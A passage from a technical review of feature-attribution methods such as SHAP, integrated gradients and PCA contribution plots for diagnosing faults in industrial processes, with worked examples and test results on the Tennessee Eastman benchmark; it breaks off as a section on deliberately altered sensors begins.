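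Engineers can also draw the groups from the plant diagram, which shows every vessel, instrument, valve and control loop:

1. Put all sensors of the same quantity in one group.
2. Add the valve command of any controller that acts on that quantity.
3. Merge small groups that belong to the same piece of equipment.
4. Fix the groups before looking at any fault.

In the Tennessee Eastman process, these rules would group together the reactor temperature, the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water and the command to its cooling-water valve. SHAP and integrated gradients ranked these three variables highest for Fault 11, though in different orders, so both would identify the same group.

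Grouping signals by the diagram has an advantage over clustering them by correlation. A controller that holds a temperature steady removes most of its normal variation, so the temperature may correlate only weakly with the valve that controls it, and clustering would then separate the two. Changes in production rate can make signals at opposite ends of a plant rise and fall together, so clustering might group them.

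Grouping variables also has drawbacks. If the engineer sums absolute scores, ten variables with a noise score of 0.5 each total 5 even without a fault, so it is safer to compare each group's score with its own scores in normal operation. If a group contains both the cause and its symptoms, the engineer can use its score to find the part of the plant to inspect, but not to identify which part needs repair.

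### Credit for a sensor the model never uses

Marginal and conditional SHAP treat correlated sensors differently, as a very simple model shows:

f = x₁

Suppose two sensors, x₁ and x₂, are each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The model ignores x₂, and both sensors read 2.

Marginal SHAP replaces an absent x₁ with its average, 0, whatever x₂ reads. Only x₁ can change the output, so the scores are 2 and 0. Conditional SHAP replaces an absent x₁ with the value that x₂ would lead one to expect, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The output therefore depends on the known variables as follows:

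| Known variables | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

If x₁ comes first, it adds 2 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first under conditional SHAP, it adds 1.8 and x₁ adds the remaining 0.2. The averages are (2 + 0.2)/2 = 1.1 for x₁ and (0 + 1.8)/2 = 0.9 for x₂, so x₂ gets nearly half the credit even though the model never uses it.

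Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index a share of the credit, and the scores of the other variables fell.

The correlation of 0.9 comes from normal operation, and a sensor fault breaks it. If x₂ drifts to 2 while x₁ correctly stays at 0, the model's output stays at 0. Marginal SHAP gives both sensors 0, but conditional SHAP gives −0.9 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂. Conditional SHAP also gives x₂ 0.9 when both sensors correctly read 2, so you can't tell from that score alone whether the temperature rose or the instrument drifted.

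### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues call marginal SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data", and argue that which one to use depends on the application. They tested each method in a setting where it should do well.

Researchers compared marginal and conditional SHAP on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They replaced each applicant's highest-ranked variables with average values, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, because conditional SHAP had given credit to variables that the model did not use.

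In one test of conditional SHAP, researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then trained a lasso to predict the response and ranked the genes by their attributions. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 true genes than marginal SHAP because it could credit genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. Marginal SHAP also did better when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, so part of the benefit can come from the choice of model.

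An engineer looking for a fault wants to know about the plant, but that may not be enough reason to prefer conditional SHAP. In the gene experiment, the true causes were all among the inputs, and the response was their sum. In a plant, however, the fault is often unmeasured and the readings are its effects, so spreading credit over correlated signals adds more symptom variables to the list. This may help if the engineer intends to check ten candidates, but it makes the top rank less meaningful.

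Aas and colleagues favour conditional SHAP in general and warn that Kernel SHAP can be very wrong when inputs are correlated. In one simulation with ten variables, Kernel SHAP had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method. In a mortgage example, one group of variables did most to raise a customer's predicted risk of default according to their method, but did most to lower it according to Kernel SHAP.

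These errors are distances from the exact conditional values, so they count as errors only if the user wants those values. Some of the confusion comes from how Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP. They defined it by conditional averages, but their Kernel SHAP algorithm computes marginal ones, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

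Kumar and colleagues see problems with both versions and call the choice "a catch-22". Conditional SHAP needs a model of how every set of variables depends on every other, and its scores change when someone adds a redundant signal. Suppose the output is the product of two independent deviations, A and B, with averages of 0 and current values of 1. Each scores ½. Now the plant's database also stores a copy of B, called C:

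| Variables in the explanation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| A, B and the copy C | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A was tied and now clearly leads, although neither the plant nor the model's output has changed. Adding the scores of B and C afterwards gives only 0.33. Treating B and C as a single player restores the tie, which is another reason to group duplicate signals before computing the scores.

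*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP as a source of controversy. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes that conditional SHAP is "fundamentally flawed" for correlated variables because it turns correlations into effects that do not exist. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends marginal SHAP for explaining a model and conditional SHAP for explaining the system behind it. If that system has a causal structure, the paper recommends using it instead of correlations. For fault diagnosis, marginal SHAP is better for checking what a detector responds to, and conditional SHAP can recover relevant signals that the model ignored, but neither can identify which of two correlated variables changed first.

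### Physically impossible readings

Marginal SHAP mixes values from the fault sample with values from normal samples, and many of the mixtures could never occur in a plant. For example, a mixture might combine a fully open valve with the flow it would have when nearly closed. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them are largely arbitrary, but they still affect the scores.

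Marginal SHAP mixes old and new readings, which is a particular problem for a detector designed to raise an alarm when readings do not fit together. If two thermometers on one pipe both rise from 0 to 4 because the plant has moved to a higher load, the old and new states are both normal, with a detection index of 0. Marginal SHAP also evaluates the mixtures (4, 0) and (0, 4), and a PCA detector gives each an index of 8. Each thermometer then gets a score of 0, because its change raises the index by 8 when made first and lowers it by 8 when made second.

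An autoencoder need not be so symmetrical. Suppose it gives (4, 0) an index of 8 and (0, 4) an index of 2, since no training data determine either number. The scores are then

φ₁ = ½(8 − 0) + ½(0 − 2) = 3

φ₂ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(0 − 8) = −3

If a real fault elsewhere raises the alarm at the same time, the first thermometer is ranked with a score of 3 that does not reflect anything happening in the plant. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers exploited this dependence by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved fairly on SHAP's artificial mixtures, so the models looked fair in the explanations.

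Conditional SHAP avoids most of these mixtures, but it has to estimate the absent variables from the known ones. It learns to do this from normal data, and a fault sample lies outside that data by definition. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, still list highly correlated inputs and dynamical systems, both of which are present in a plant, among the conditions that explanation methods struggle with in engineering.

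### Smearing in contribution plots

Process engineers had met a related problem, called smearing, in contribution plots long before SHAP. A faulty variable changes the contributions of variables that the fault did not affect, which can make a sound sensor look faulty and hide the faulty one. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, credit Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde with first reporting smearing in 2000.

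Smearing happens because PCA compresses all the readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds every reading from them. For example, a PCA model of three variables might have a single principal component with loadings (0.8, 0.5, 0.33). If the sensor for variable 1 reads one unit too high and the other two are exactly normal, then x = (1, 0, 0).

1. PCA compresses the sample to one number, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
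2. It rebuilds the sample as 0.8 × (0.8, 0.5, 0.33) = (0.64, 0.40, 0.26).
3. The reconstruction errors are (0.36, −0.40, −0.26).
4. Their squares, the plain contributions, are 0.13, 0.16 and 0.07.

Variable 2 has the tallest bar, even though its sensor is working correctly. Variable 1 has the largest loading, so the reconstruction stays close to its wrong reading and its error is small. The same wrong reading pulls the reconstruction of variable 2 away from its correct value. A larger fault would not change the ranking, because all three contributions would grow in proportion.

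Alcala and Qin (2009), in *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring*, proposed a different measure. For each variable in turn, it asks how far SPE would fall if an engineer could change that reading alone to the best possible value. Write eᵢ for the reconstruction error xᵢ − x̂ᵢ, and cᵢᵢ for 1 minus the sum of the variable's squared loadings. Then

best correction of variable i = eᵢ / cᵢᵢ

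reconstruction-based contribution = eᵢ² / cᵢᵢ

The values of cᵢᵢ in the example are 0.36, 0.75 and 0.89.

| Variable | Plain contribution | Best correction (subtracted from the reading) | Reconstruction-based contribution | SPE after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | 0.13 | 1.00 | **0.36** | 0 |
| 2 | **0.16** | −0.53 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.07 | −0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The faulty variable now ranks first, and its best correction is exactly the size of the fault. Smearing remains, since variables 2 and 3 have contributions of 0.21 and 0.08 even though neither is faulty. The new contributions add up to more than the SPE of 0.36, so they are not shares of the alarm.

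### What the guarantee covers

Alcala and Qin proved that if only one sensor is faulty and its error is so large that normal variation in the sample is negligible, that sensor always has the largest reconstruction-based contribution. Plain contributions do not guarantee this even under the same conditions.

Let cᵢⱼ be the entries of the matrix I − PPᵀ. A fault of size f in variable j alone produces the errors eᵢ = cᵢⱼ f. The contribution of variable j is therefore cⱼⱼ f², and that of any other variable i is cᵢⱼ² f²/cᵢᵢ. SPE cannot be negative, which requires cᵢᵢcⱼⱼ ≥ cᵢⱼ², so variable j's contribution is at least as large as any other. This also follows without algebra, because correcting the faulty reading reduces SPE to zero and no other correction can reduce it by more.

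The guarantee of "at least as large" allows ties. For the two thermometers with SPE = (x₁ − x₂)²/2, correcting either reading to match the other reduces the SPE to zero, so both have the same contribution and the engineer still does not know which one to replace. All the contributions tie whenever PCA leaves only one direction for errors.

For smaller faults, Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults in a six-variable process. Among the faults that SPE detected, plain contributions to SPE identified the right sensor in 78.3% of cases and reconstruction-based ones in 90.9%. They also tried a combined index that adds SPE and T² after dividing each by its limit. On the same faults, plain contributions to this index were right in 95.3% of cases and reconstruction-based ones in 97.9%. In this simulation, switching from SPE to the combined index improved the accuracy of plain contributions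 more than replacing them with reconstruction-based ones did.

The guarantee does not extend to two faulty sensors or to a process fault that moves many variables. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues analysed three general methods: plain contributions, reconstruction-based ones, and "partial decomposition", which multiplies a variable's deviation from its mean by its reconstruction error. They found smearing in all three. Every formula contains a sum over all the readings, in which another variable j affects variable i with the weight

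γᵢⱼ = −(pᵢ₁pⱼ₁ + pᵢ₂pⱼ₂ + … + pᵢᵣpⱼᵣ)

where pᵢₗ is the loading of variable i on component l and r is the number of components. Correlated variables have similar loadings, so smearing between them tends to be stronger. It also changes with r, which the engineer chooses.

When Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated two faulty sensors, plain contributions to SPE were never right in more than 7% of cases. The best results overall came from ignoring PCA at this stage and ranking variables by how many standard deviations each was from its own normal mean. With one faulty sensor, contribution plots beat this ranking only when the fault was small. They therefore advise engineers to use all the variables together to detect a fault but to look at them one by one to locate it, unless the principal components have a clear physical meaning.

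Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, reached a similar conclusion using simulated data with 10 to 1,000 variables and data from a simulated yeast fermentation. Ranking variables one by one usually did at least as well as the multivariate methods. An exception was SPE in data sets with about as many variables as samples, where plain and reconstruction-based contributions did better.

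These tests favour the simple ranking because the researchers altered one to three readings and left the rest at normal values, so the altered variables are usually the furthest from normal. In a real process fault, symptom variables may deviate most, and this ranking would then put them first.

### One formula with three baselines

Zhuo and colleagues proved that, for a PCA detector, plain and reconstruction-based contributions are both special cases of integrated gradients. Recall that integrated gradients multiply the distance from the baseline by the average slope along the way. The slope of SPE with respect to xᵢ is 2eᵢ, so the proof needs only a suitable baseline for each method:

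- For plain contributions, the baseline is the sample's own reconstruction, x̂. The error of variable i is zero there and grows evenly to eᵢ at the sample, so the average slope is eᵢ. The distance is xᵢ − x̂ᵢ = eᵢ, and the score is eᵢ².
- For reconstruction-based contributions, the baseline is the sample with only variable i corrected. The error of variable i is again zero at the start, so the average slope is eᵢ. The distance is the correction, eᵢ/cᵢᵢ, and the score is eᵢ²/cᵢᵢ. Each variable has a different baseline, which is why these scores do not add up to SPE.

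With the normal average as the baseline, the same calculation gives xᵢ × eᵢ. This is partial decomposition, and it is also the Shapley value of SPE for that baseline. Applying SHAP to a PCA detector in this way therefore reproduces an existing contribution plot.

The three baselines fail on different faults. The table below uses the loadings from the earlier example and shows the top-ranked variable in bold. In the second case, the plant runs at low load, where the correct readings would be (−1.6, −1, −0.66), and sensor 1 again reads one unit too high.

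| Faulty sensors | Readings | Plain | Reconstruction-based | SHAP, average baseline | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.13, **0.16**, 0.07 | **0.36**, 0.21, 0.08 | **0.36**, 0, 0 | **1**, 0, 0 |
| 1, at low load | (−0.6, −1, −0.66) | 0.13, **0.16**, 0.07 | **0.36**, 0.21, 0.08 | −0.22, **0.40**, 0.17 | 0.6, **1**, 0.66 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.00, 0.12, **0.18** | 0.00, 0.16, **0.21** | −0.04, **0.35**, 0 | **1**, **1**, 0 |

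SHAP shows no smearing in the first case because variables 2 and 3 have not moved from the baseline. At low load, both have moved for a harmless reason, and SHAP ranks variable 2 first. A baseline at the same load would correct this. Load does not affect reconstruction-based contributions, which depend only on the reconstruction errors, but they rank the one fault-free sensor first when the other two fail together.

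### SHAP on an autoencoder

Some researchers have presented SHAP as a remedy for smearing. In *Break the Trade-Off Relationship between Detection and Diagnosis Performance*, Jang, Moon and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial autoencoder, in which a second network pushes the compressed data towards a chosen distribution. They applied SHAP to an index that combines the compressed data and the reconstruction error. They compared the results with those of a traditional reconstruction-based method on a simulated stirred reactor and the Tennessee Eastman process, and reported that SHAP isolated the faulty variables well, "reducing the smearing effect". The journal version, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fault Diagnosis of Industrial Processes* (Jang, Pilario and colleagues, 2025), reports "exact fault diagnosis" for single and multiple faults.

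The claim is plausible for some sensor faults. Comparison with a normal baseline removes credit from variables that have not moved, as the first row of the table shows. An autoencoder's reconstruction errors smear for the same reason PCA's do, so SHAP could help there too.

But the result does not show that SHAP caused the improvement, because Jang and colleagues' method also differs from conventional ones in its detector and index. In Alcala and Qin's simulation, a combined index alone raised the accuracy of plain contributions from 78.3% to 95.3%. A fair test would apply SHAP and reconstruction-based contributions to the same autoencoder and index, with the plant at several loads.

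Takeishi made a cleaner comparison on the car data, using the same PCA model and index throughout. With maximum values inserted, conditional Shapley values ranked the altered variable first in 48.4% of trials, against 31.6% for plain contributions. With minimum values, the figures were 48.4% and 27.1%. This is independent evidence that Shapley values can reduce smearing errors, though they were still wrong more than half the time, and the comparison did not include reconstruction-based contributions.

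Takeishi also warned that Kernel SHAP's assumption of independent inputs is poorly suited to anomaly detection, which relies on the inputs being correlated. The evidence for conditional Shapley values on PCA therefore may not apply to standard SHAP software applied to an autoencoder.

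## Tests on the Tennessee Eastman faults

Researchers who simulate a Tennessee Eastman fault know exactly which disturbance caused it, while engineers in a real plant seldom know the cause of a fault. But the standard signals do not record most of these disturbances, so researchers have to decide which variable counts as the right answer before they can grade an attribution method's ranking of variables.

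### How studies choose the right answer

*SCCAM* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from the group that averaged Deep SHAP scores on this process, evaluated a fault classifier on two faults. In Fault 10, the simulator varies the temperature of the C feed. In Fault 11, it varies the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system. Following a 2015 diagnosis study, the paper gives the "true root causes" as the stripper temperature, XMEAS(18), for Fault 10 and the reactor temperature, XMEAS(9), for Fault 11. But it also explains that the C feed temperature influences the stripper and that the cooling water affects the reactor. Both labels are therefore symptoms, used in place of causes that the data do not contain.

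The data set contained 22 measurements and no valve commands, so no method could rank the cooling-water valve first. *Root-KGD* counts the command to that valve as the right answer for Fault 4, in which the same cooling water arrives at the wrong temperature. A method that named the reactor temperature for both faults would therefore be wrong about Fault 4 in *Root-KGD* but right about Fault 11 in the other study.

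Zhuo and colleagues based their labels on a textbook's descriptions of the faults and on earlier diagnosis studies, and for some faults they accepted several variables as correct.

| Fault | What the simulator disturbs | Accepted answer | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Inlet temperature of the reactor cooling water | Command to the cooling-water valve | *Root-KGD* |
| 6 | Supply of A | Flow of A, or the command to its valve | Zhuo and colleagues |
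| 10 | Temperature of the C feed | Stripper temperature | Li and colleagues |
| 11 | Inlet temperature of the reactor cooling water | Reactor temperature | Li and colleagues |
| 14 | Reactor cooling-water valve (sticks) | Valve command, reactor temperature, or outlet temperature of the cooling water | Zhuo and colleagues |

Only the flow of A in Fault 6 directly measures the disturbed quantity. In Fault 14, the valve command is the signal closest to the fault, and the two temperatures change because the valve no longer follows its command. A method that ranks the reactor temperature first still counts as right, even though it has found an effect of the fault. Accepting three of the 33 variables instead of one also raises the chance that a random ranking counts as right from 3% to 9%.

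Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021), in *Explainability*, define root causes as the inputs "most correlated to the occurrence of the faults", which deviate significantly from their normal course once the fault has begun. This definition includes symptoms, such as a valve that a controller opens wide in response to a fault. They checked their rankings for Faults 1 and 2 by plotting the top variables over time, and all of them departed from normal. But both faults change the composition of stream 4, which no standard signal records, so every variable that passed the check was a symptom.

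Researchers who simulate their own data know the root cause of each fault, so they don't need a stand-in for it. *Root-cause Analysis for Time-series Anomalies via Spatiotemporal Graphical Modeling* (2018) simulates five variables linked by linear equations and breaks one to four of the links to create 30 test cases. However, this system is much easier to diagnose than a chemical plant.

### Four kinds of test

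Once they have a ranking, researchers test it in four main ways:

| Test | Procedure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Expert plausibility | An engineer compares the top variables with the physics of the fault | Agreement with the engineer's expectations |
| Insertion or deletion | Researchers swap readings between a normal and a faulty sample in order of rank, and record the model's output | Consistency |
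| Removal and retraining | Researchers train a new model without the top variables and compare its accuracy with the old one's | Information that the remaining variables cannot replace |
| Comparison with labels | Researchers look up the position of the labelled variable in the ranking | Correctness, provided the label is right |

In the earlier example of two thermometers, an accurate attribution does well on the first three tests but fails the comparison with the true cause. It ranks the downstream thermometer first, ahead of the noisier one at the source of the fault. An engineer would find this plausible because the downstream reading really is too high. Replacing that reading with a normal one removes 94% of the change in the model's output, and training a model without the downstream thermometer lowers the accuracy from 98.0% to 69.1%.

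Plausibility is a weak test in a plant with recycle streams, where an engineer can find a physical connection between almost any two variables. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Fault Classification in the Tennessee Eastman Process*, Avanashilingam and Velayudhan split each signal into a slow trend and a faster cyclic part, trained a classifier on each and combined the two. This raised accuracy from 93.19% to 94.56%. They then computed mean SHAP values and wrote that the links between variables and faults help with "targeted root cause analysis". One of their two examples links the trend in the flow of the A feed to Fault 5. That fault changes the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, while the A feed enters the plant upstream, at the reactor. The recycle stream may connect them, but the ranking alone does not show that it does. Their other example is Fault 20, whose cause is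 unknown, so nobody can check whether the ranking is right. They leave process engineers to interpret the rankings.

### Labelled causes for 14 faults

Zhuo and colleagues measured both consistency and correctness, using 33 variables and 14 faults. Their main measure of correctness is an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Here it has a simple meaning. Pair every labelled variable with every unlabelled one:

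correctness AUC = share of pairs in which the labelled variable has the higher score

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5. If a fault has only one labelled variable and it ranks r-th of 33, the AUC is (33 − r)/32. An AUC of 0.4 means the variable ranks about 20th, compared with an average of 17th place for a random ranking.

A second measure of correctness is the sum of the labelled variables' scores. The insertion and deletion tests measure consistency. The insertion test starts from a normal sample and inserts the faulty readings in order of rank. The faster the model's output rises, the closer the result is to 1. The deletion test instead replaces faulty readings with normal ones, so a low result is good.

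The first model was an autoencoder that served as a detector:

| Method | Correctness AUC | Score on labelled variables | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIGX | 0.382 | 0.041 | **0.922** | **0.256** |
| ABIGX, one variable at a time | **0.478** | **0.055** | 0.903 | 0.275 |
| Contribution plot | 0.326 | 0.028 | 0.896 | 0.283 |
| Plain gradients | 0.470 | 0.051 | 0.897 | 0.292 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.045 | 0.913 | 0.267 |

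Every method scored about 0.9 on insertion but below 0.5 on correctness. The rankings matched what the detector responded to but placed the labelled causes no higher than a random order would on average. ABIGX, the most consistent method, came fourth of five on correctness.

The second model was a neural network that classified the faults. Zhuo and colleagues used DeepLIFT only on this model, because they considered the method unsuited to the detector.

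| Method | Correctness AUC | Score on labelled variables | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIGX | 0.557 | **0.075** | **0.890** | **0.032** |
| ABIGX, one variable at a time | 0.584 | 0.073 | 0.723 | 0.121 |
| ABIGX, baseline from class probabilities | **0.608** | 0.074 | 0.726 | 0.135 |
| Plain gradients | 0.573 | 0.072 | 0.732 | 0.133 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.415 | 0.045 | 0.886 | 0.043 |
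| DeepLIFT | 0.400 | 0.037 | 0.876 | 0.042 |

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients again combined high consistency with correctness below 0.5. Ranking the six methods by insertion gives roughly the reverse of ranking them by correctness AUC, with a rank correlation of −0.71. The insertion test therefore cannot substitute for a test of correctness on these data, though this does not establish a general rule, because three of the six methods are versions of ABIGX.

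Fourteen faults make a small sample. If each fault has one label and counts as one independent ranking, a method that ranks at random would get an average AUC between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of cases. With two labels per fault, the range narrows to about 0.39 to 0.61. So the contribution plot did worse than chance on the detector, but most of the other results, whether above or below 0.5, could be due to chance, including the best ABIGX version's 0.608. The sums of scores are also modest. If each method's scores add up to 1, as seems likely from their size, an equal split among 33 variables would give each labelled variable 0.030.

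The classifier results also conflict with the theory of fault class smearing in the same paper. In its linear example, integrated gradients gave much less credit to irrelevant variables than plain gradients did. On the simulated plant, plain gradients had the higher correctness AUC, 0.573 against 0.415. Feedback control may explain this. Integrated gradients scale a variable's credit by its distance from the baseline, and a controller that returns the reactor temperature to its set point reduces that distance to nearly zero. Plain gradients do not depend directly on the distance. This would also explain why ABIGX, which does not use the normal state as its baseline, did better than integrated gradients on the classifier, but not why it did no better on the detector.

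Zhuo and colleagues ran the same comparison on images of silicon wafers, in which defective chips form patterns such as a ring or a scratch, and the labels are the pixels of the defect. There, the correctness AUC was 0.814 for integrated gradients and 0.812 for DeepLIFT, about twice their values on the plant data. A defect in an image stays where it is, and no controller moves other pixels to compensate for it. This suggests that the low scores on the Tennessee Eastman process come largely from the plant and its labels, not from a general weakness of the methods. (Even on the wafers, the labelled pixels show where the defect is, not which machine caused it.)

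These results have some limits as a test of the usual procedure. They do not include SHAP, and they are averages over all 14 faults, so they do not show whether the methods did better on faults with a recorded cause, such as Fault 6. None of the measures is top-1 accuracy, either. A low AUC shows that labelled variables tend to rank low, but not how often the top-ranked variable is wrong. For example, if the three labelled variables of Fault 14 rank 1st, 30th and 33rd, the AUC is only 32/90 = 0.36, although the top-ranked variable is an accepted answer.

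The paper's illustrations show better results than its averages. In the Fault 14 example, ABIGX gives the accepted variables the highest scores on the detector, but its average AUC on the detector over all faults was 0.382.

### Removing variables and retraining

Researchers have also used retraining to compare four attribution methods on this process: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. They trained neural networks to detect the faults and used each method to select the most relevant variables. Then they trained new networks without those variables and compared the detection rates. Removing the variables selected by Gradient SHAP changed the detection rates the most.

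This result shows that Gradient SHAP selected variables that were hard to replace, but not that the faults began in those variables. In the thermometer example, a method that selected the symptom variable would win the comparison, because a network loses far more accuracy without that variable than without the root-cause variable.

Redundant sensors also distort the test. Suppose a reactor has three thermometers. If one method selects all three, the new network loses the reactor temperature. If another method selects one thermometer and two unrelated signals, the new network still receives the temperature from the other two thermometers, and its detection rate may hardly fall. A small drop therefore does not prove that a variable was irrelevant.

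Agarwal and colleagues retrained in the opposite direction, removing the variables with the lowest scores. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a network's output and passes it backward layer by layer. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed to the weighted sum in the next layer:

R_l = Σ [ x_l w_lu / (Σ x_l w_lu + ε) ] × R_u

Here x_l is the value of a unit in the lower layer and w_lu its weight in the sum for unit u of the layer above. R_u is the relevance of that upper unit, the outer sum runs over all upper units, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The procedure has four steps:

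1. Train the network and compute the relevance of each input for every correctly classified sample.
2. Average the relevances over those samples.
3. Remove the inputs below a threshold, initially 1% of the highest average.
4. Retrain, and repeat until accuracy on separate validation data stops improving.

The study used 17 faults, leaving out Faults 3, 9 and 15 because they are very hard to detect. Pruning the network's inputs from 52 to 24 raised detection accuracy from 91.55% to 93.23%. For identifying which fault had occurred, pruning to 33 inputs raised accuracy from 81.90% to 83.15%. Adding past readings and pruning again raised detection accuracy to 96.43% and identification accuracy to 88.41%. These gains may be somewhat overstated because, according to one description of the procedure, the relevances were computed on the test data.

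Pruning helps a network with few training samples because it leaves fewer irrelevant inputs to overfit. But like any filter based on attribution, it can delete the root-cause variable. In the thermometer example, a threshold of 1% would remove the thermometer at the source if its noise were more than 5 degrees instead of 2.

### A comparison on two faults

Li and colleagues compared root-cause rankings on a harder task, with only 20 training samples per fault and 4,780 from normal operation. Their network computes attention maps, which are learned weights that show which inputs it emphasizes. They averaged the maps over each fault's samples and named the variable with the highest weight as the root cause. They compared this with another form of attention and with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a network's internal features, on two versions of a convolutional network.

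The paper's own method ranked the labelled variable first for both faults. With one network, Grad-CAM found the reactor temperature for Fault 11, but with the other it found neither fault's labelled variable. The other form of attention did not give a stable answer. The paper's method also found the labelled variable in a simulated stirred-tank heater with five variables and a fault in the steam valve's position.

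The Tennessee Eastman result is unlikely to be luck, since a random choice among 22 variables would be right on both faults only once in 484 attempts. However, each ranking came from a differently trained network. The proposed network classified 72.16% of the test samples correctly, while the one with the other form of attention classified only 55.22%. Attributions from a network that often fails to recognize a fault are unlikely to explain it well, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the attribution method from the effect of the network. It also leaves out the simplest alternative, ranking variables by how far they deviate from normal, which might well find the same two temperatures.

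The classifier's output is more informative than the ranking here. Fault 11 is a random variation in the cooling water's inlet temperature, so a correct classification already identifies the physical disturbance. The ranking points to the reactor temperature, which is an effect of that disturbance. Attribution is more useful when a detector raises an alarm for an unfamiliar fault, or when engineers know a type of fault only by its symptoms.

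Researchers have also applied integrated gradients to a Tennessee Eastman classifier's predictions on individual samples, with the plant's normal state as the baseline. They report accurate explanations of these predictions and suggest that developers could use them to improve the network and operators could use them to decide how to respond. Accuracy here means consistency, which is enough for developers, who want to know what the network relies on, but operators also need correctness.

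### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The retraining tests and the comparisons by Zhuo and colleagues and Li and colleagues date from 2023 or earlier. Fault classifiers have improved since then, but more recent attribution studies of this process have added little evidence on whether the attributions are correct. Gravanis and colleagues judged their rankings mainly by whether they made physical sense, and dos Santos and colleagues tested whether the selected variables were enough to detect the faults. Studies that graded attributions more strictly have mostly addressed a different question or used different data.

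Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, asks for the type of fault instead of a variable. The simulator sets the fault type, so the correct answer is known exactly, without a proxy variable. Kim gave seven large language models a numerical summary of each run, a description of the plant and definitions of the candidate faults. On 150 runs covering six classes, the models chose the right class 64.67% of the time. This rose to 77.43% when they also saw the prediction of a conventional classifier, which reached 83.33% by itself. Kim chose a classifier that makes enough mistakes for the models to correct, so 83.33% is not the best a classifier can do. Grading by fault type avoids the problem of unmeasured causes, but it works only for faults already on the list of candidates.

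Other researchers have moved to data from systems in which someone altered a known component. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, studied water-treatment plants and a building's ventilation system. Ranking every sensor by a simple statistical score misplaced the true cause in 79–100% of cases. One reason is that a cause's own signal may not rise above its usual level. For example, a valve may be stuck at an ordinary position while everything downstream of it changes.

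They also criticize top-k accuracy, the share of faults for which the true variable is among the first k, because it mixes two kinds of failure. They measure these separately:

- Retrieval@K is the share of faults for which the true cause is among the K candidates that a method considers.
- Rerank@k is the share of those retrieved causes that the method then places among the first k.

For Fault 4 with the standard Tennessee Eastman signals, retrieval fails for every K because the root cause, the cooling water inlet temperature, is not among the candidates. A better attribution method cannot correct this without a measurement of that temperature, which a sensor on the water supply could provide.

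An answer key can also list more than one variable. *MATERO-RCA* (Tao, Huang and Xiao, 2026) looks for the set of variables that together explain an alarm. It also checks whether only a variable's reading is wrong, as with a faulty sensor, or the variable has physically changed and affected others. It needs a causal graph of the plant as input, which most attribution studies do not have.

Researchers could run a stricter test on the Tennessee Eastman process than they usually have. The extra outputs of the revised simulator by Bathelt and colleagues would put the disturbed quantity among the inputs for Faults 1 to 5 and 8 to 12, so researchers could use it as the label. They could train one model with the extra signals and another without them, then apply SHAP, DeepLIFT and a simple ranking by deviation to both. If a method ranked the inlet temperature first when it was available and the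 reactor temperature first when it was not, its errors on the standard data would come from missing sensors. If it ranked the reactor temperature first even when the inlet temperature was available, the cause would lie in the model or the attribution.

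## Tests on sensors and actuators that were deliberately altered

When an experimenter overwrites a sensor reading or forces a valve to a chosen position, the location of the fault is known. The altered signal is also one of the variables that the attribution method ranks, so evaluators don't have to choose a stand-in, such as the reactor temperature for Fault 11. Security researchers have recorded many such cases, because an attacker who gets into a plant's network can do damage by falsifying its signals. For diagnosis, it matters little whether an attacker or a broken part caused a wrong level reading.

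Even when researchers know which variable was altered, finding it is not easy for an attribution method. *From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker fixes the level reading of a water plant's first tank at a low value. The controller therefore keeps the inflow pump running and the outlet valve closed, and the tank overflows. The level reading is the root cause, but the pump, the valve and the later stages of the plant also behave abnormally.

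### The altered signals

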